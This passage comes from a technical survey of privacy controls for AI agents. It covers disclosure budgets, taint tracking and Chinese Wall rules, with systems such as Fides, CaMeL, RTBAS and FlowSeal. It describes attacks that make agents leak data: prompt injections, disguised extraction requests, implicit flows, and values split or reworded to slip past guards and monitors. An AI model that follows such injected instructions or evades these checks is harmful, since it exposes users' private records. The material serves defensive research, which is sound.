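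The next day the shop asks again. The new seven-day window overlaps the old one by six days, which the first answer ruled out. A "yes" would therefore identify the exact day and leave only the year unknown, giving the shop a 1 in 37 chance of guessing the full date. The monitor refuses the query whether the true answer is yes or no, and it needs no specific rule against overlapping windows to do so.

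Under this monitor, the inquirer's chance of guessing the secret in one try never exceeds the threshold. The probabilistic auditing of Kenthapadi and his co-authors instead limits how much an answer may change the inquirer's beliefs. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) puts limits like the monitor's into database policies, so an owner can require that a named user's belief in a given statement stay below a given probability. The company could allow one manager to be 80% sure that Dana is leaving and hold everyone else to 20%.

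Exact calculation becomes impractical when the secret has very many possible values. The monitor therefore uses approximations that never understate the inquirer's chances of guessing the secret, but because they can overstate them, it refuses some queries needlessly. Calderón Trilla and colleagues' analysis works well for programs that do linear arithmetic on whole numbers, so it could handle payroll totals but not a mailbox.

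The guarantee also requires that the inquirer's actual initial beliefs fall within the range the monitor assumes, and that he learns nothing about the secret from other sources. Differential privacy does not require the first condition, but Calderón Trilla and colleagues object that ε has no clear connection to any harm. The objection is fair, since translating an ε of 0.1 into a confidence of 52.5% required an assumption about the manager's prior beliefs.

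### A ledger for written answers

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a disclosure budget to text. To limit what the cloud provider learns, a small language model on the user's device reads the private document, and a stronger model in the cloud receives only what the user approves, such as the question. The two models write the answer together.

Yuan and colleagues first had to close a leak in the messages between the small model on the user's device and the large one in the cloud. In one common method, the small model drafts the next few words and the large one accepts or rejects them. If the user asks whether he can afford a transfer, the small model might draft "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". If the large model rejects the draft, the balance doesn't appear in the answer, but the cloud provider has already received it. In their system, ADLER, the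 device sends only the beginning of the answer as it will appear to the user, so the content of the messages gives the provider no information beyond what is in the answer.

A ledger on the device limits how much the answer itself reveals. For each token (a word or part of a word), it compares the probabilities the system would use without the document to those it uses with the document. It deducts the difference from a budget measured in nats, a unit of information of about 1.44 bits. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the document, and the document raises "yes" to 90%, the ledger deducts 0.37 nats. Raising "yes" to 100% would use 0.69 nats. As the budget runs out, the system reduces the document's influence on the wording, eventually to nothing.

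With a budget of β nats, the transcript reveals on average at most β nats of information about the document beyond what the user approved. Because this limits only the average, it still allows large leaks some of the time. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would allow the transcript to reveal the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. At that budget, Yuan and colleagues' bound on the provider's chance of guessing the code is 34%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a budget of about 0.006 nats.

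They tested the system by planting such codes in 96 documents and asking for the code in half of them. With no budget limit, ADLER put the code in 46 of 48 answers. With budgets of 4 and 16 nats it never did, although the 16-nat budget has no theoretical guarantee of protection because it exceeds the 13.8 nats in the code. The provider never received the code from ADLER except through the answer. The drafting method never put the code in an answer, but it sent the complete code to the provider in 5 of 48 cases.

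The budgets that protected the codes were far too small for another task. Yuan and colleagues hid the numbers in 300 school mathematics problems from the cloud model, while the small model could read them. In a single run, accuracy depended on the budget as follows:

| Budget per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (cloud model alone) | 1.2% |
| 16 nats | 1.3% |
| 32 nats | 6.0% |
| 64 nats | 49.0% |
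| Unlimited | 75.3% |

The cloud model solved 87.0% of the problems when it was sent them in full. When it instead wrote a program with placeholders for the numbers, and the device ran that program privately on the real ones, they solved 69.1%, almost as many as with the unlimited ledger, without disclosing anything derived from the numbers. Where a task allows this, it is a better choice than a large budget. For short answers to questions about documents, a small budget is more practical. The median answer used 10 nats, and on one of the two main test sets a cap of 16 nats preserved the benefit of consulting the document.

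The amounts recorded in the ledger also add up across answers, so Yuan and colleagues say it should cover each document for as long as people ask about it. Four answers at 4 nats each total 16 nats, enough to remove any guarantee for a six-digit code.

### Prices per field

*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent whose planning model runs in the cloud while its files stay on a local machine. The planner sees only a description of each file, made up of fields with a limited choice of values, and asks local software to carry out operations on the files. Enough of these fields, though harmless individually, could together identify a file.

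Each file therefore has its own disclosure budget, and revealing a field uses a set amount of it: 0.5 for the kind of file, 2.0 for its role (such as "authentication module"), 1.0 for each tag about its contents, and 3.0 for each link to another file. A description with the kind, the role, two content tags and one link uses 7.5. The software blocks any release that would exceed the file's budget, and revealing the same field again uses none of it. Yu and colleagues set the amounts by judging how identifying each field is, and they do not present the scheme as a full information-theoretic guarantee.

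To show why some limit is needed, they had an adversary match descriptions to the right file among 15 candidates, with no budget in force. Guessing at random succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised this to 33.5%, adding the role to 78.6%, and using all the fields in the test to 94.1%. These results also give reason to doubt the amounts deducted from the budget, because the kind and the role together deduct only 2.5, less than a single link, yet they were enough to identify most files.

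Yu and colleagues also varied the budget. They scored plan quality from 0 to 1 by comparing the operations in a plan with those the task needs. The score was 0.801 with either the standard budget or three-quarters of it, but fell to 0.639 with half and 0.513 with a quarter.

In the main test of accumulation, the budgets carried over across 58 tasks. By the end, they were exhausted in all ten areas of work, and the software had completely blocked access to eight files. Average plan quality was 0.767, compared with 0.773 when each task had fresh budgets. Quality changed more in individual areas. It fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks, because several tasks needed the same files, and rose in some other areas. The planner kept the descriptions it had already received, which probably explains why exhausting the budgets did so little harm overall.

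No password, key or other planted secret reached the planner in any of these runs. The fixed format of the descriptions, rather than the budget, kept such items out at every budget that Yu and colleagues tried.

### Rewriting tool arguments

Differential privacy adds noise to what a tool returns. An agent also discloses information in the arguments it sends to tools. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) argues that noise is a poor fit for these arguments because they must follow a format. If an email address is slightly altered, it is invalid or belongs to somebody else, and if a date is slightly altered, the agent books the wrong day.

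Their software instead rewrites each call to contain only what the tool needs. It can remove an optional field, replace a value with a more general one, substitute an invented value in a valid format, or shorten a value, for example by rounding coordinates. In their example, a user asks about the weather near his oncologist, and the agent's call to the weather service includes the name and full address of a cancer centre. The software changes this to "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast.

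Li and Xu calculate a privacy cost for each call. They give every sensitive item that the tool doesn't need a sensitivity score from 1 to 4, multiply it by a factor based on how trusted the recipient is, and add up the results. The factor is 1 for a weather service with no data agreement. The centre's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, so the total is 10 for the original call and 0 for the rewritten one.

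Across 307 calls by three models, rewriting reduced this measure of disclosure by 81.2% to 92.0%, and every rewritten call remained valid. But when Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed addresses that the service needed. The reductions also cover only the data that the software detected, and its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

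Rewriting leaves less sensitive information for later calls to build on, but it doesn't cap the total disclosed. In 13 multi-call scenarios, the number of sensitive items that could link one call to another fell from 17 to 5. Li and Xu leave session-wide disclosure budgets to future work. One evasion they tried succeeded completely. It split a sensitive value across several fields so that no single field looked sensitive.

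### Price, cap and reset

The main advantage of a budget is that the owner doesn't have to list forbidden inferences. A differentially private payroll tool limits what anyone can learn about Dana's salary from its answers, whether they use a tracker, a grid of colleagues or a method nobody has thought of yet. But the owner has to choose the cap, how much of it each release uses and when the budget resets.

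Deciding how much each disclosure should deduct from the budget is the hardest of these for agents. Under differential privacy, a theorem guarantees that all the answers together reveal no more than the sum of their deductions. PlanTwin and *ToolMinimize* also add up deductions, but people chose the amounts, and nothing guarantees that a combination reveals no more than the sum of its parts. Li and Xu acknowledge that a name together with a health condition is more revealing than either alone, and that their measure ignores this. This is the aggregation problem, so a budget with hand-set amounts can fail in the cases it is meant to catch. The owner could deduct extra for dangerous combinations, but would need a list of them.

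A cap is easier to choose when the owner can translate it into a chance of guessing a particular secret, as they can with the belief monitor and the ledger. The owner may then find that no cap is satisfactory. Keeping the chance of guessing a six-digit code to 0.1% requires a cap of 0.006 nats, but the mathematics problems needed more than 64 nats to get close to the best result. Likewise, no choice of ε would give the HR company's managers useful totals for a team of six while hiding each member's pay.

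Resetting a budget restores the inquirer's allowance but doesn't erase what he has learned. If the payroll tool allows a total ε of 1 each month and salaries change once a year, a manager who uses the full allowance every month can accumulate 12, by simple addition, before the figures change. A separate budget for each session gives even weaker protection, and someone with several accounts can use several budgets at once. But a budget that never resets eventually stops the work. PlanTwin's budgets ran out within 58 tasks, and a company that used it every day would soon have to choose between renewing them and letting its planner work without new information about the files.

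## Labels and taint tracking: following data from source to output

A disclosure budget limits how much information leaves a system, whoever receives it. But a director may be entitled to see the whole payroll and a recruiter none of it. To account for this difference, information flow control labels each piece of data by sensitivity, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label against the destination before anything goes out.

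### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the method its standard form. Her model consists of places that hold information, such as files and variables, processes that move information between them, and a finite set of labels. A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Information may flow only upwards, to labels that are at least as sensitive. The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. If a program computes a value from items labelled A₁ to Aₙ, it may put that value in a place labelled B only if

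A₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ → B

The join of two military levels is the higher one. Labels can also be sets. Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A file based on medical and financial records has the label {medical, financial}, and its contents may flow only to places whose labels include both. She showed that under a few natural assumptions the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which every pair has a join.

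*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to agents and labels each item with a list of the people who may read it. The join of two labels is the list of people who appear on both. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read the payroll totals, and Ben, Carl and Eve may read the staff appraisals, only Ben and Carl may read a memo based on both.

Suppose the HR assistant uses three levels, in rising order: public, staff and payroll. A director asks it to summarise the design team's costs and send the summary to her and an outside consultant.

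| Step | Label of the data | Label of the assistant's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | Public | Public |
| Reads the team's calendars | Staff | Staff |
| Gets the team's total pay | Payroll | Payroll |
| Writes the summary | Payroll | Payroll |

The director has payroll clearance, so the assistant may send her the summary. The consultant's address counts as public, so the guard blocks the second email. The guard doesn't need to read the text, because the summary would have the payroll label even if it reported only that costs are much the same as last year. Security engineers call this run-time method taint tracking, because protected data taints whatever the program derives from it.

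Denning also showed that if each operation obeys the flow rule, any sequence of them does too. For policies that labels can express, this removes the weakness of per-action guards. The guard still checks one call at a time, but the label on the context carries forward the relevant information from earlier calls. The guard can therefore block an agent from emailing an outsider after it reads a sensitive file.

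### Flows without copying

Denning distinguished two ways information moves through a program. In an explicit flow, the program copies a value or computes something from it. In an implicit flow, the value determines whether the program does something else. Her example is "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

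Suppose the HR assistant has worked out Dana's salary, and a manager tells it to send the company newsletter to a recruiter only if Dana earns over 70,000. The newsletter contains nothing from payroll, but a recruiter who knows of the arrangement can tell whether she earns more than that by whether it arrives. If the manager repeats this with other thresholds, halving the range each time, seven rounds narrow a salary between 40,000 and 140,000 to a range of about 800.

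A tracker can cover implicit flows by labelling decisions as well as data. Denning describes an abstract computer by Fenton, the Data Mark Machine, that does this. When a program enters a branch that depends on a protected value, the machine raises the label of the program's current position to include that value's label. It checks this label before every write and lowers it when the program leaves the branch. On such a machine, the decision to send the newsletter would have the payroll label, so the machine would block the newsletter. If Dana earns less, the program never tries to send it, so the recruiter gets nothing in either case and learns nothing about her pay.

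The same trick works against a database that checks only the answer it returns. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns over 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to either figure, but which one she gets tells her whether Charlie earns over 100,000. AgentCrypt treats the result as depending on all three salaries, so only someone entitled to all three may read it. Software outside the model enforces this by encrypting the result so that Alice can't decrypt it.

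### Over-tainting and declassification

Fenton's machine can lower the label when a program leaves a branch, because the branch ends at a definite line. Once a salary is in a language model's context, there is no definite point where its influence ends. It might affect anything the model writes later, so a cautious tracker has to keep the payroll label on all of it. This problem is called over-tainting, or label creep. For example, after a single payroll look-up, the HR assistant couldn't tell an outside caterer how many people are coming to lunch.

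The usual remedy is declassification, which the payroll tool already depends on. Each salary has the payroll label, so under the join rule their total should have it too, but the company lets ordinary managers see totals for groups of four or more. AgentCrypt handles such cases with pre-approved tools that compute a fixed function, such as an average across companies, and attach a more permissive label to the result.

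For free text, someone has to judge each release. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents under restricted permissions, notes that researchers classify release policies by what is released, who may release it, where and when. In that software, each approval covers one release of one exact text to one recipient, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless email and then add a salary to it.

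If a person had to approve every message, there would be little point in having an agent. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for declassification. The agent systems below differ mainly in how they avoid or reverse over-tainting.

### Hiding data from the model that plans

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow from data flow. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the design, which builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern:

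1. A planning model reads the user's request and turns it into a program of tool calls before anything untrusted arrives.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores tool results that contain untrusted data in variables. The planning model knows the variables' names but not their contents.
3. If a step involves understanding text, such as summarising an email, a separate "quarantined" model does it. That model has no tools, and its output goes into another variable.
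4. Before each call, the software checks the labels on the call against a policy.

If a director asks for the design team's total by email, the program only has to query payroll and pass the result to the email tool. The figure never reaches the planning model. The drawback, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so an agent built this way can't work through a to-do list whose items aren't known in advance.

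Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model read some tool results directly. After each tool call, it compares the label of every field in the result with the label of the context. Fields that wouldn't raise the context's label go straight to the model, and the rest go into variables. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but then the context takes on the variable's label and later actions become more restricted.

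A limited form of declassification falls between these options. The planning model can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the output, for example to yes or no. The label then records that the output is a single bit, which a policy may treat more leniently than free text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planning model reads only that output. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

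Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Some of the data contains prompt injections. Labels can also state how trustworthy data is, with "untrusted" above "trusted", so anything derived from an untrusted email counts as untrusted. The policy forbids actions such as payments when untrusted data has influenced the decision. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

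| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Taint tracking of the whole context | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, while none succeeded against either tracked agent with the checks on. Fides recovered some of the task completion lost under simple tracking in every area except travel, where the policy allowed most of the necessary tools anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 16% more tasks on average than the simple tracker. Many of its remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent.

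Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. In practice, a user has to approve an unprotected agent's important actions, so counting its results as if it worked alone makes it look better than it is. They instead counted how often an agent needs approval. Even basic flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the labels and policies into account when planning, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with Fides. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do all ten without asking again. They left out the equivalent for secrets, because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

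These results are little evidence of how well Fides protects confidentiality, since in the AgentDojo tests it moved data into variables only because the data was untrusted, never because it was secret. Fides also guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, so implicit flows can get through. For example, if the newsletter's text is in a variable with a public label, Fides may let the agent send it to the recruiter even when the choice to send it depended on Dana's salary. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing implicit flows would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after any protected read. A related weakness is that a policy that judges each yes-or-no answer separately and allows one would also allow seven, which is enough to complete the search for Dana's salary.

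### Estimating what an output depends on

RTBAS lets the model read its sources directly, but only those it needs for the next step. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, observed that an agent's next action usually depends on a small part of its history, and that models cope well when irrelevant parts are missing. Their system works as follows:

1. It divides the history into regions, such as one field of a tool result, each with its own label.
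2. A component called the screener estimates which regions the next output depends on.
3. The system joins the labels of those regions and masks every region whose label isn't at or below the result.
4. The model chooses its next call from what remains.
5. If the joined label breaks the policy for that call, the user has to approve it.

The HR assistant could therefore still email the caterer after the payroll look-up. The screener would select the calendar and leave out the salaries, so the email would get only the calendar's label.

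Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and identifies the relevant regions. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One attack fell outside the policy because it was in text written by the user, which was labelled trusted. Without attacks, task completion was 10% lower with the language model screener than with no defence, and 7.4% lower with the attention-based screener. Cost and delay roughly doubled. A banking task took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents with the language model as screener, compared with 4.4 seconds and 1.5 cents without it.

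They also tested confidentiality on 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. An ideal system would ask the user whenever a call was about to release private data and otherwise not interfere. Asking before every call was unnecessary in 29.7% of cases, and masking all private data removed something the task needed in 51.4%. With the model as screener, the rates were 8.1% and 10.8%.

According to Zhong and colleagues, a mistake by the screener can't compromise security, because the model never receives masked data. If the screener doesn't select the salaries, the assistant can't use them. But the screener reads the whole history, so a protected value can influence which regions it selects, and through them what the agent does. This is another implicit flow, which masking doesn't remove.

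### A separate model as declassifier

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, consider an outsider who tries to extract private records by talking to someone's personal agent. Many defences ask the agent to recognise such attempts. Shim and colleagues get around them without any prompt injection, by making disclosure look like ordinary work. In one attack, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In another, she sends the request by email but has the agent write the details elsewhere. The most successful attack uses an implicit flow. The outsider lists true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which reveals the true ones without the agent writing anything sensitive.

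The FlowSeal system puts the decision outside the agent's conversation. The owner registers sensitive records in advance. Software intercepts every tool call and tracks which of these records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to someone, the software lets the call through if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a blacklist. For anyone else, it calls a separate model, the declassifier, which receives only the protected records and the proposed text and returns SAFE or BLOCKED.

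The percentages below are the shares of sensitive items that leaked, with FlowSeal and with a detailed prompt that made the agent check identities and obtain consent.

| Attack | Consent-checking prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the prompt. It raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and increased the delay by 37%. But it was too restrictive when the owner was willing to share. In those tests, the recipient got only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

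Shim and colleagues also measured over-tainting by replacing the declassifier with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient once the agent had read something protected. Leaks in the shared-page attack stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let every such message through, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of the items. Nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends on the declassifier's decisions. Their proof that no protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient also assumes that the declassifier never wrongly outputs SAFE.

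### Data flow control inside the database

All these systems start from the results that tools return. A database can track flows more finely, because it can identify exactly which rows went into each answer. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes using this for "data flow control". An administrator writes a policy about which rows may contribute to a result, and the database enforces it on every query, whichever agent or person sends it.

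The policies use provenance, a record of how each output row came about. If a database joins row a₁ with b₁, joins a₁ with b₂, and then adds up the results, the output has the provenance

a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂

Here × means the database used two rows together, and + means it combined the alternatives. One policy from Summers and colleagues drops any output row based on fewer than three people if the user is a member of the public. Another stops a query that merges ethnic groups in school statistics, because US law requires schools to report them separately.

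Recording full provenance can slow a query by a factor of more than 10,000, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). To avoid this, the database rewrites the query to include the policy's test, for example by counting the contributors during the calculation. *Agentic Data Environments* found that this caused almost no slowdown on five database engines. *Data Flow Control* (2026) also argues that each policy needs its own rewriting to avoid the overhead of recording provenance.

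The HR company could use such a policy to require every total to cover at least four employees. This is the old limit on group size in another form, so the manager's two totals, for ten people and for the same ten plus Dana, would both pass. Summers and colleagues recognise this problem and leave enforcement over a series of queries as an open challenge. They suggest starting with rules whose violations no later query can undo.

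*Environment Steering* extends the approach from single queries to an agent's actions. It records the agent's run as database tables and checks each proposed action against them. A policy can call a language model for judgements about meaning, but the data-flow checks remain deterministic.

### What happens when a model paraphrases

A simple filter searches outgoing text for the protected value. It would catch "72,000" in an email, but not "slightly more than her predecessor". The label-based systems differ in how well they handle such indirect disclosures.

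| System | What happens to a reworded secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and Fides | The new text inherits the labels of everything the model read, whatever the wording | Harmless text inherits them too |
| RTBAS | The text inherits the labels of the regions that the screener selected, and the model can't reword a masked region | The screener may select too much or too little |
| FlowSeal | The declassifier compares the text with the protected records | The declassifier may not recognise the secret |
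| Data flow control in the database | The database tracks rows only until it returns the answer | What the model writes afterwards is outside its view |

Fides can track paraphrased data because its calculation doesn't depend on the wording. FlowSeal avoids much of the over-tainting by using the meaning of the text, but Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main source of errors. Its declassifier sometimes misses a sensitive value that the agent has reworded or placed in a longer sentence, and sometimes blocks a message that merely mentions a protected record by name.

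In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that labels on sources and tools are too coarse. In one of their cases, a hidden instruction on a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo but to reword it. A tracker that watches only the route from web page to memo would flag this memo, but it would also flag any honest memo based on a web page. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, examines the log after a run and compares texts by meaning. If it finds no similarity, it tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect source, which amounts to comparing runs. On 400 scenarios they built, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed flows and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for their version of Fides.

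That result doesn't show that NeuroTaint protects data better, because NeuroTaint finds flows after the event, whereas Fides blocks calls. A system that blocks calls can tolerate more false alarms than one meant to trace what happened. However, Cai and colleagues' cases reveal a practical gap. An agent may store a confidential forecast in its memory on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. Unless the software stores the label with the text, the agent retrieves the forecast without its label.

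### What the join cannot express

Even if every label is right and the tracker never loses one, the join of two staff labels is still staff. A summary of three months of calendar entries, each labelled staff, is therefore also labelled staff, even if it shows that the company is about to close a department. Similarly, the manager may see each of the two payroll totals, so the joined label also lets him see the difference between them, which is Dana's salary.

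The tracker has followed the data correctly, and the fault is in the rule for combining labels. Denning argued that if A may flow to C and B may flow to C, then A ⊔ B must be allowed to flow to C. Otherwise a program could copy each item to a separate place labelled C and then combine the two copies. In her example with the three kinds of record, no label can describe a clerk who may see medical records or financial records but never both. She derived this rule and the guarantee about sequences from the same requirement, that a program must not be able to do in several permitted steps what it may not do in one. That requirement makes it safe to check one step at a time, but it also prevents the labels from marking a combination as more sensitive than its parts.

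T. Y. Lin made this mismatch the definition of the aggregation problem. The NCSC report by Ashby and colleagues explains his approach. Lin distinguished the label that the join produces from the real sensitivity of the data, which only the owner can state. For items x₁ to xₙ, an aggregation problem exists whenever

real(x₁, …, xₙ) ≠ real(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ real(xₙ)

Usually the left side is higher, but Lin also allowed for the reverse, as with sums and averages. Both cases occur in the HR payroll. The total for ten people is less sensitive than the ten salaries, so the company has to declassify it. Two such totals together can be more sensitive than either one, and no tracker will raise their label. Lin's formal work covers data association, such as the link between a name and a salary, and not cardinal aggregation. But for the same reason, the join doesn't reflect the added sensitivity of many calendar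 entries together.

An agent can exploit the mismatch unintentionally. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user wanted the password changed if any recent transaction looked suspicious. Fides hid the transactions' untrusted subject lines and showed the model only amounts and dates. The model decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This violated no policy, because everything the model had read was trusted. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to read why Dana is absent could infer the reason from dates and meetings it is allowed to read, and the conclusion would have only the labels of those dates and meetings.

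Declassification creates a similar gap for data that does have a high label. Shim and colleagues describe, but do not solve, an attack in which an agent spreads one protected fact over several messages. Like any other per-action guard, their declassifier checks each message separately, so it might find every one safe.

A guard could catch some of these cases if it had the owner's list of sensitive combinations and a record of what each recipient already had. It would also need a record of which sources the data came from, because a label records only how sensitive they were. Lin proposed a way to choose which items to reclassify so that nobody can assemble a sensitive combination from low items alone.

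## Rules about combinations and past actions

Since the join can't mark a combination as more sensitive than its parts, the owner has to name the sensitive combinations. A company might forbid anyone to connect a name with a salary, or bar an agent that has read one file from opening another. Software can enforce such rules exactly, but they cover only the combinations that someone thought to write down.

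### Moving the link into its own table

Data association has the simplest remedy, which Dorothy Denning and Teresa Lunt both proposed. Ashby and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional company whose project names are unclassified and whose client names are classified at a low level, while information about which client sponsors which project is classified at a high level. The company removes anything that links clients to projects from the project and client tables, then stores the pairs in a third table with a high label.

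A user with low clearance can list every project and every client but can't match projects to clients. Matching them requires reading the third table, so the result automatically gets the high label. The ordinary label rules work because the combination is now an item with its own label.

The HR company could keep names in one table, salaries in another, and the link between them in a third that only directors can read. An assistant with access to the first two tables could describe how salaries are distributed but not say what Dana earns. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, the table that matched customer numbers to names was such a link. Without it, the attacker would have learned that a customer was worried about his heart, but not that the customer was John.

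The remedy fails if the remaining data recreate the link. If the salary table includes job titles and the company has only one lawyer, readers can still identify her salary. An agent that reads email may also find a message congratulating Dana on her new salary. The remedy also doesn't prevent cardinal aggregation. Ashby and colleagues note that it can keep a budget clerk away from sales data but can't stop him from reading the whole budget.

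### Choosing which items to withhold

Some sensitive combinations have no link that the owner can store separately. For these, Lin's method finds items to reclassify. It starts from "simple aggregates", his term for sets of items that are more sensitive together than their labels indicate, but that contain no smaller set with this property. Withholding any one item therefore removes the extra sensitivity.

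Ashby and colleagues give an example with ten items and four sensitive sets:

| Sensitive set | Contains A | Contains F |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | No |
| A, C, F | Yes | Yes |
| D, F, Y, Z | No | Yes |
| E, F, G, H | No | Yes |

If the owner raises A and F to a high level, every set contains a high item, so nobody can assemble any of the four from low items alone. The other eight items stay open. Raising one item would not be enough, because no item appears in all four sets. Raising F blocks three of them. To block the fourth, the owner can raise A, B or C, whichever people need least.

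For the HR company, F might be the directors' calendar, which helps reveal a planned closure when someone combines it with the hiring plan, the office lease or a list of visiting lawyers. Withholding the calendar would prevent all those combinations, but it would also deny the calendar to a receptionist who needs to book a room and will never see the lease.

### The Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), described a rule that closes an item only to people who have already seen something that conflicts with it. They had in mind analysts at a financial firm that advises competing companies. The firm groups its files by client, and groups competing clients into conflict-of-interest classes. The system records which files each analyst has opened. He may open a new file if, for every file he has opened before,

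class(old) ≠ class(new) or client(old) = client(new)

A new analyst can open any client's file first. If he opens a file on Oil Company A, he can still open one on Bank A, but he can no longer open one on Oil Company B. Had he started with Oil Company B, he would have lost access to Oil Company A instead. He can therefore see at most one client in each class of competitors. A firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts, and it may need more if all five choose the same oil company, because none of them could then work on its rival.

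Brewer and Nash argued that fixed labels can't express this policy. With three classes of three clients each, an administrator could assign every analyst one of the 27 permitted combinations in advance, but then the analysts would have no choice of clients. If a colleague fell ill and the firm wanted an analyst to take over one of her clients, his label wouldn't show whether he had already opened a competitor's files. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, responded with a way to enforce the policy using a lattice of labels.

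An agent that chooses between data sources can follow the same rule. Suppose the HR company doesn't want sickness records to influence appraisals. It puts the sickness records and the appraisal files in one conflict class and the calendars in another. A manager asks the assistant who should lead a new project. If the assistant opens the appraisals, it can no longer open the sickness records, but it can still open the calendars. The company doesn't have to predict what the assistant might conclude from seeing the appraisals and sickness records together.

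However, agents explore more than analysts do. Under this rule, if the assistant opens a sickness record just to check whether it is relevant, it loses access to the appraisals it needs. This would probably happen regularly, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents often read sensitive data they don't need. The company could reduce the problem by describing each source well enough that the assistant can tell whether it is relevant without opening it.

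The wall also has to apply to the human user. Brewer and Nash insisted on this because, if it applied to each combination of user and program, a user could open competing files through different programs. An agent's run is like one of those programs. If each run has its own wall, the manager can ask about appraisals in one run and sickness in another, then combine the answers himself.

Copying data can defeat limits on what each user may read. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to one client's files only if the user can't read confidential data about any other client. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considered this rule very restrictive and replaced it with a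 model in which conflicts change as users write. Under the original rule, an assistant that had read both the appraisals and the calendars couldn't write to either, so it couldn't add a meeting to a calendar.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The Chinese Wall needs a program that checks each action and can stop it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a program can enforce. His monitor has a record of the steps of one run so far and can end the run before the next step. It has no information about what the run would do later, or what it would have done with different data.

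Schneider treated a policy as a test on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. The monitor's limited view then imposes three conditions on any policy it enforces:

- Each run must satisfy or violate the policy by itself, because the monitor can't compare it with other runs.
- If the steps so far violate the policy, no later step can make up for it. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't wait for a correction.
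- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject the run at some point.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them.

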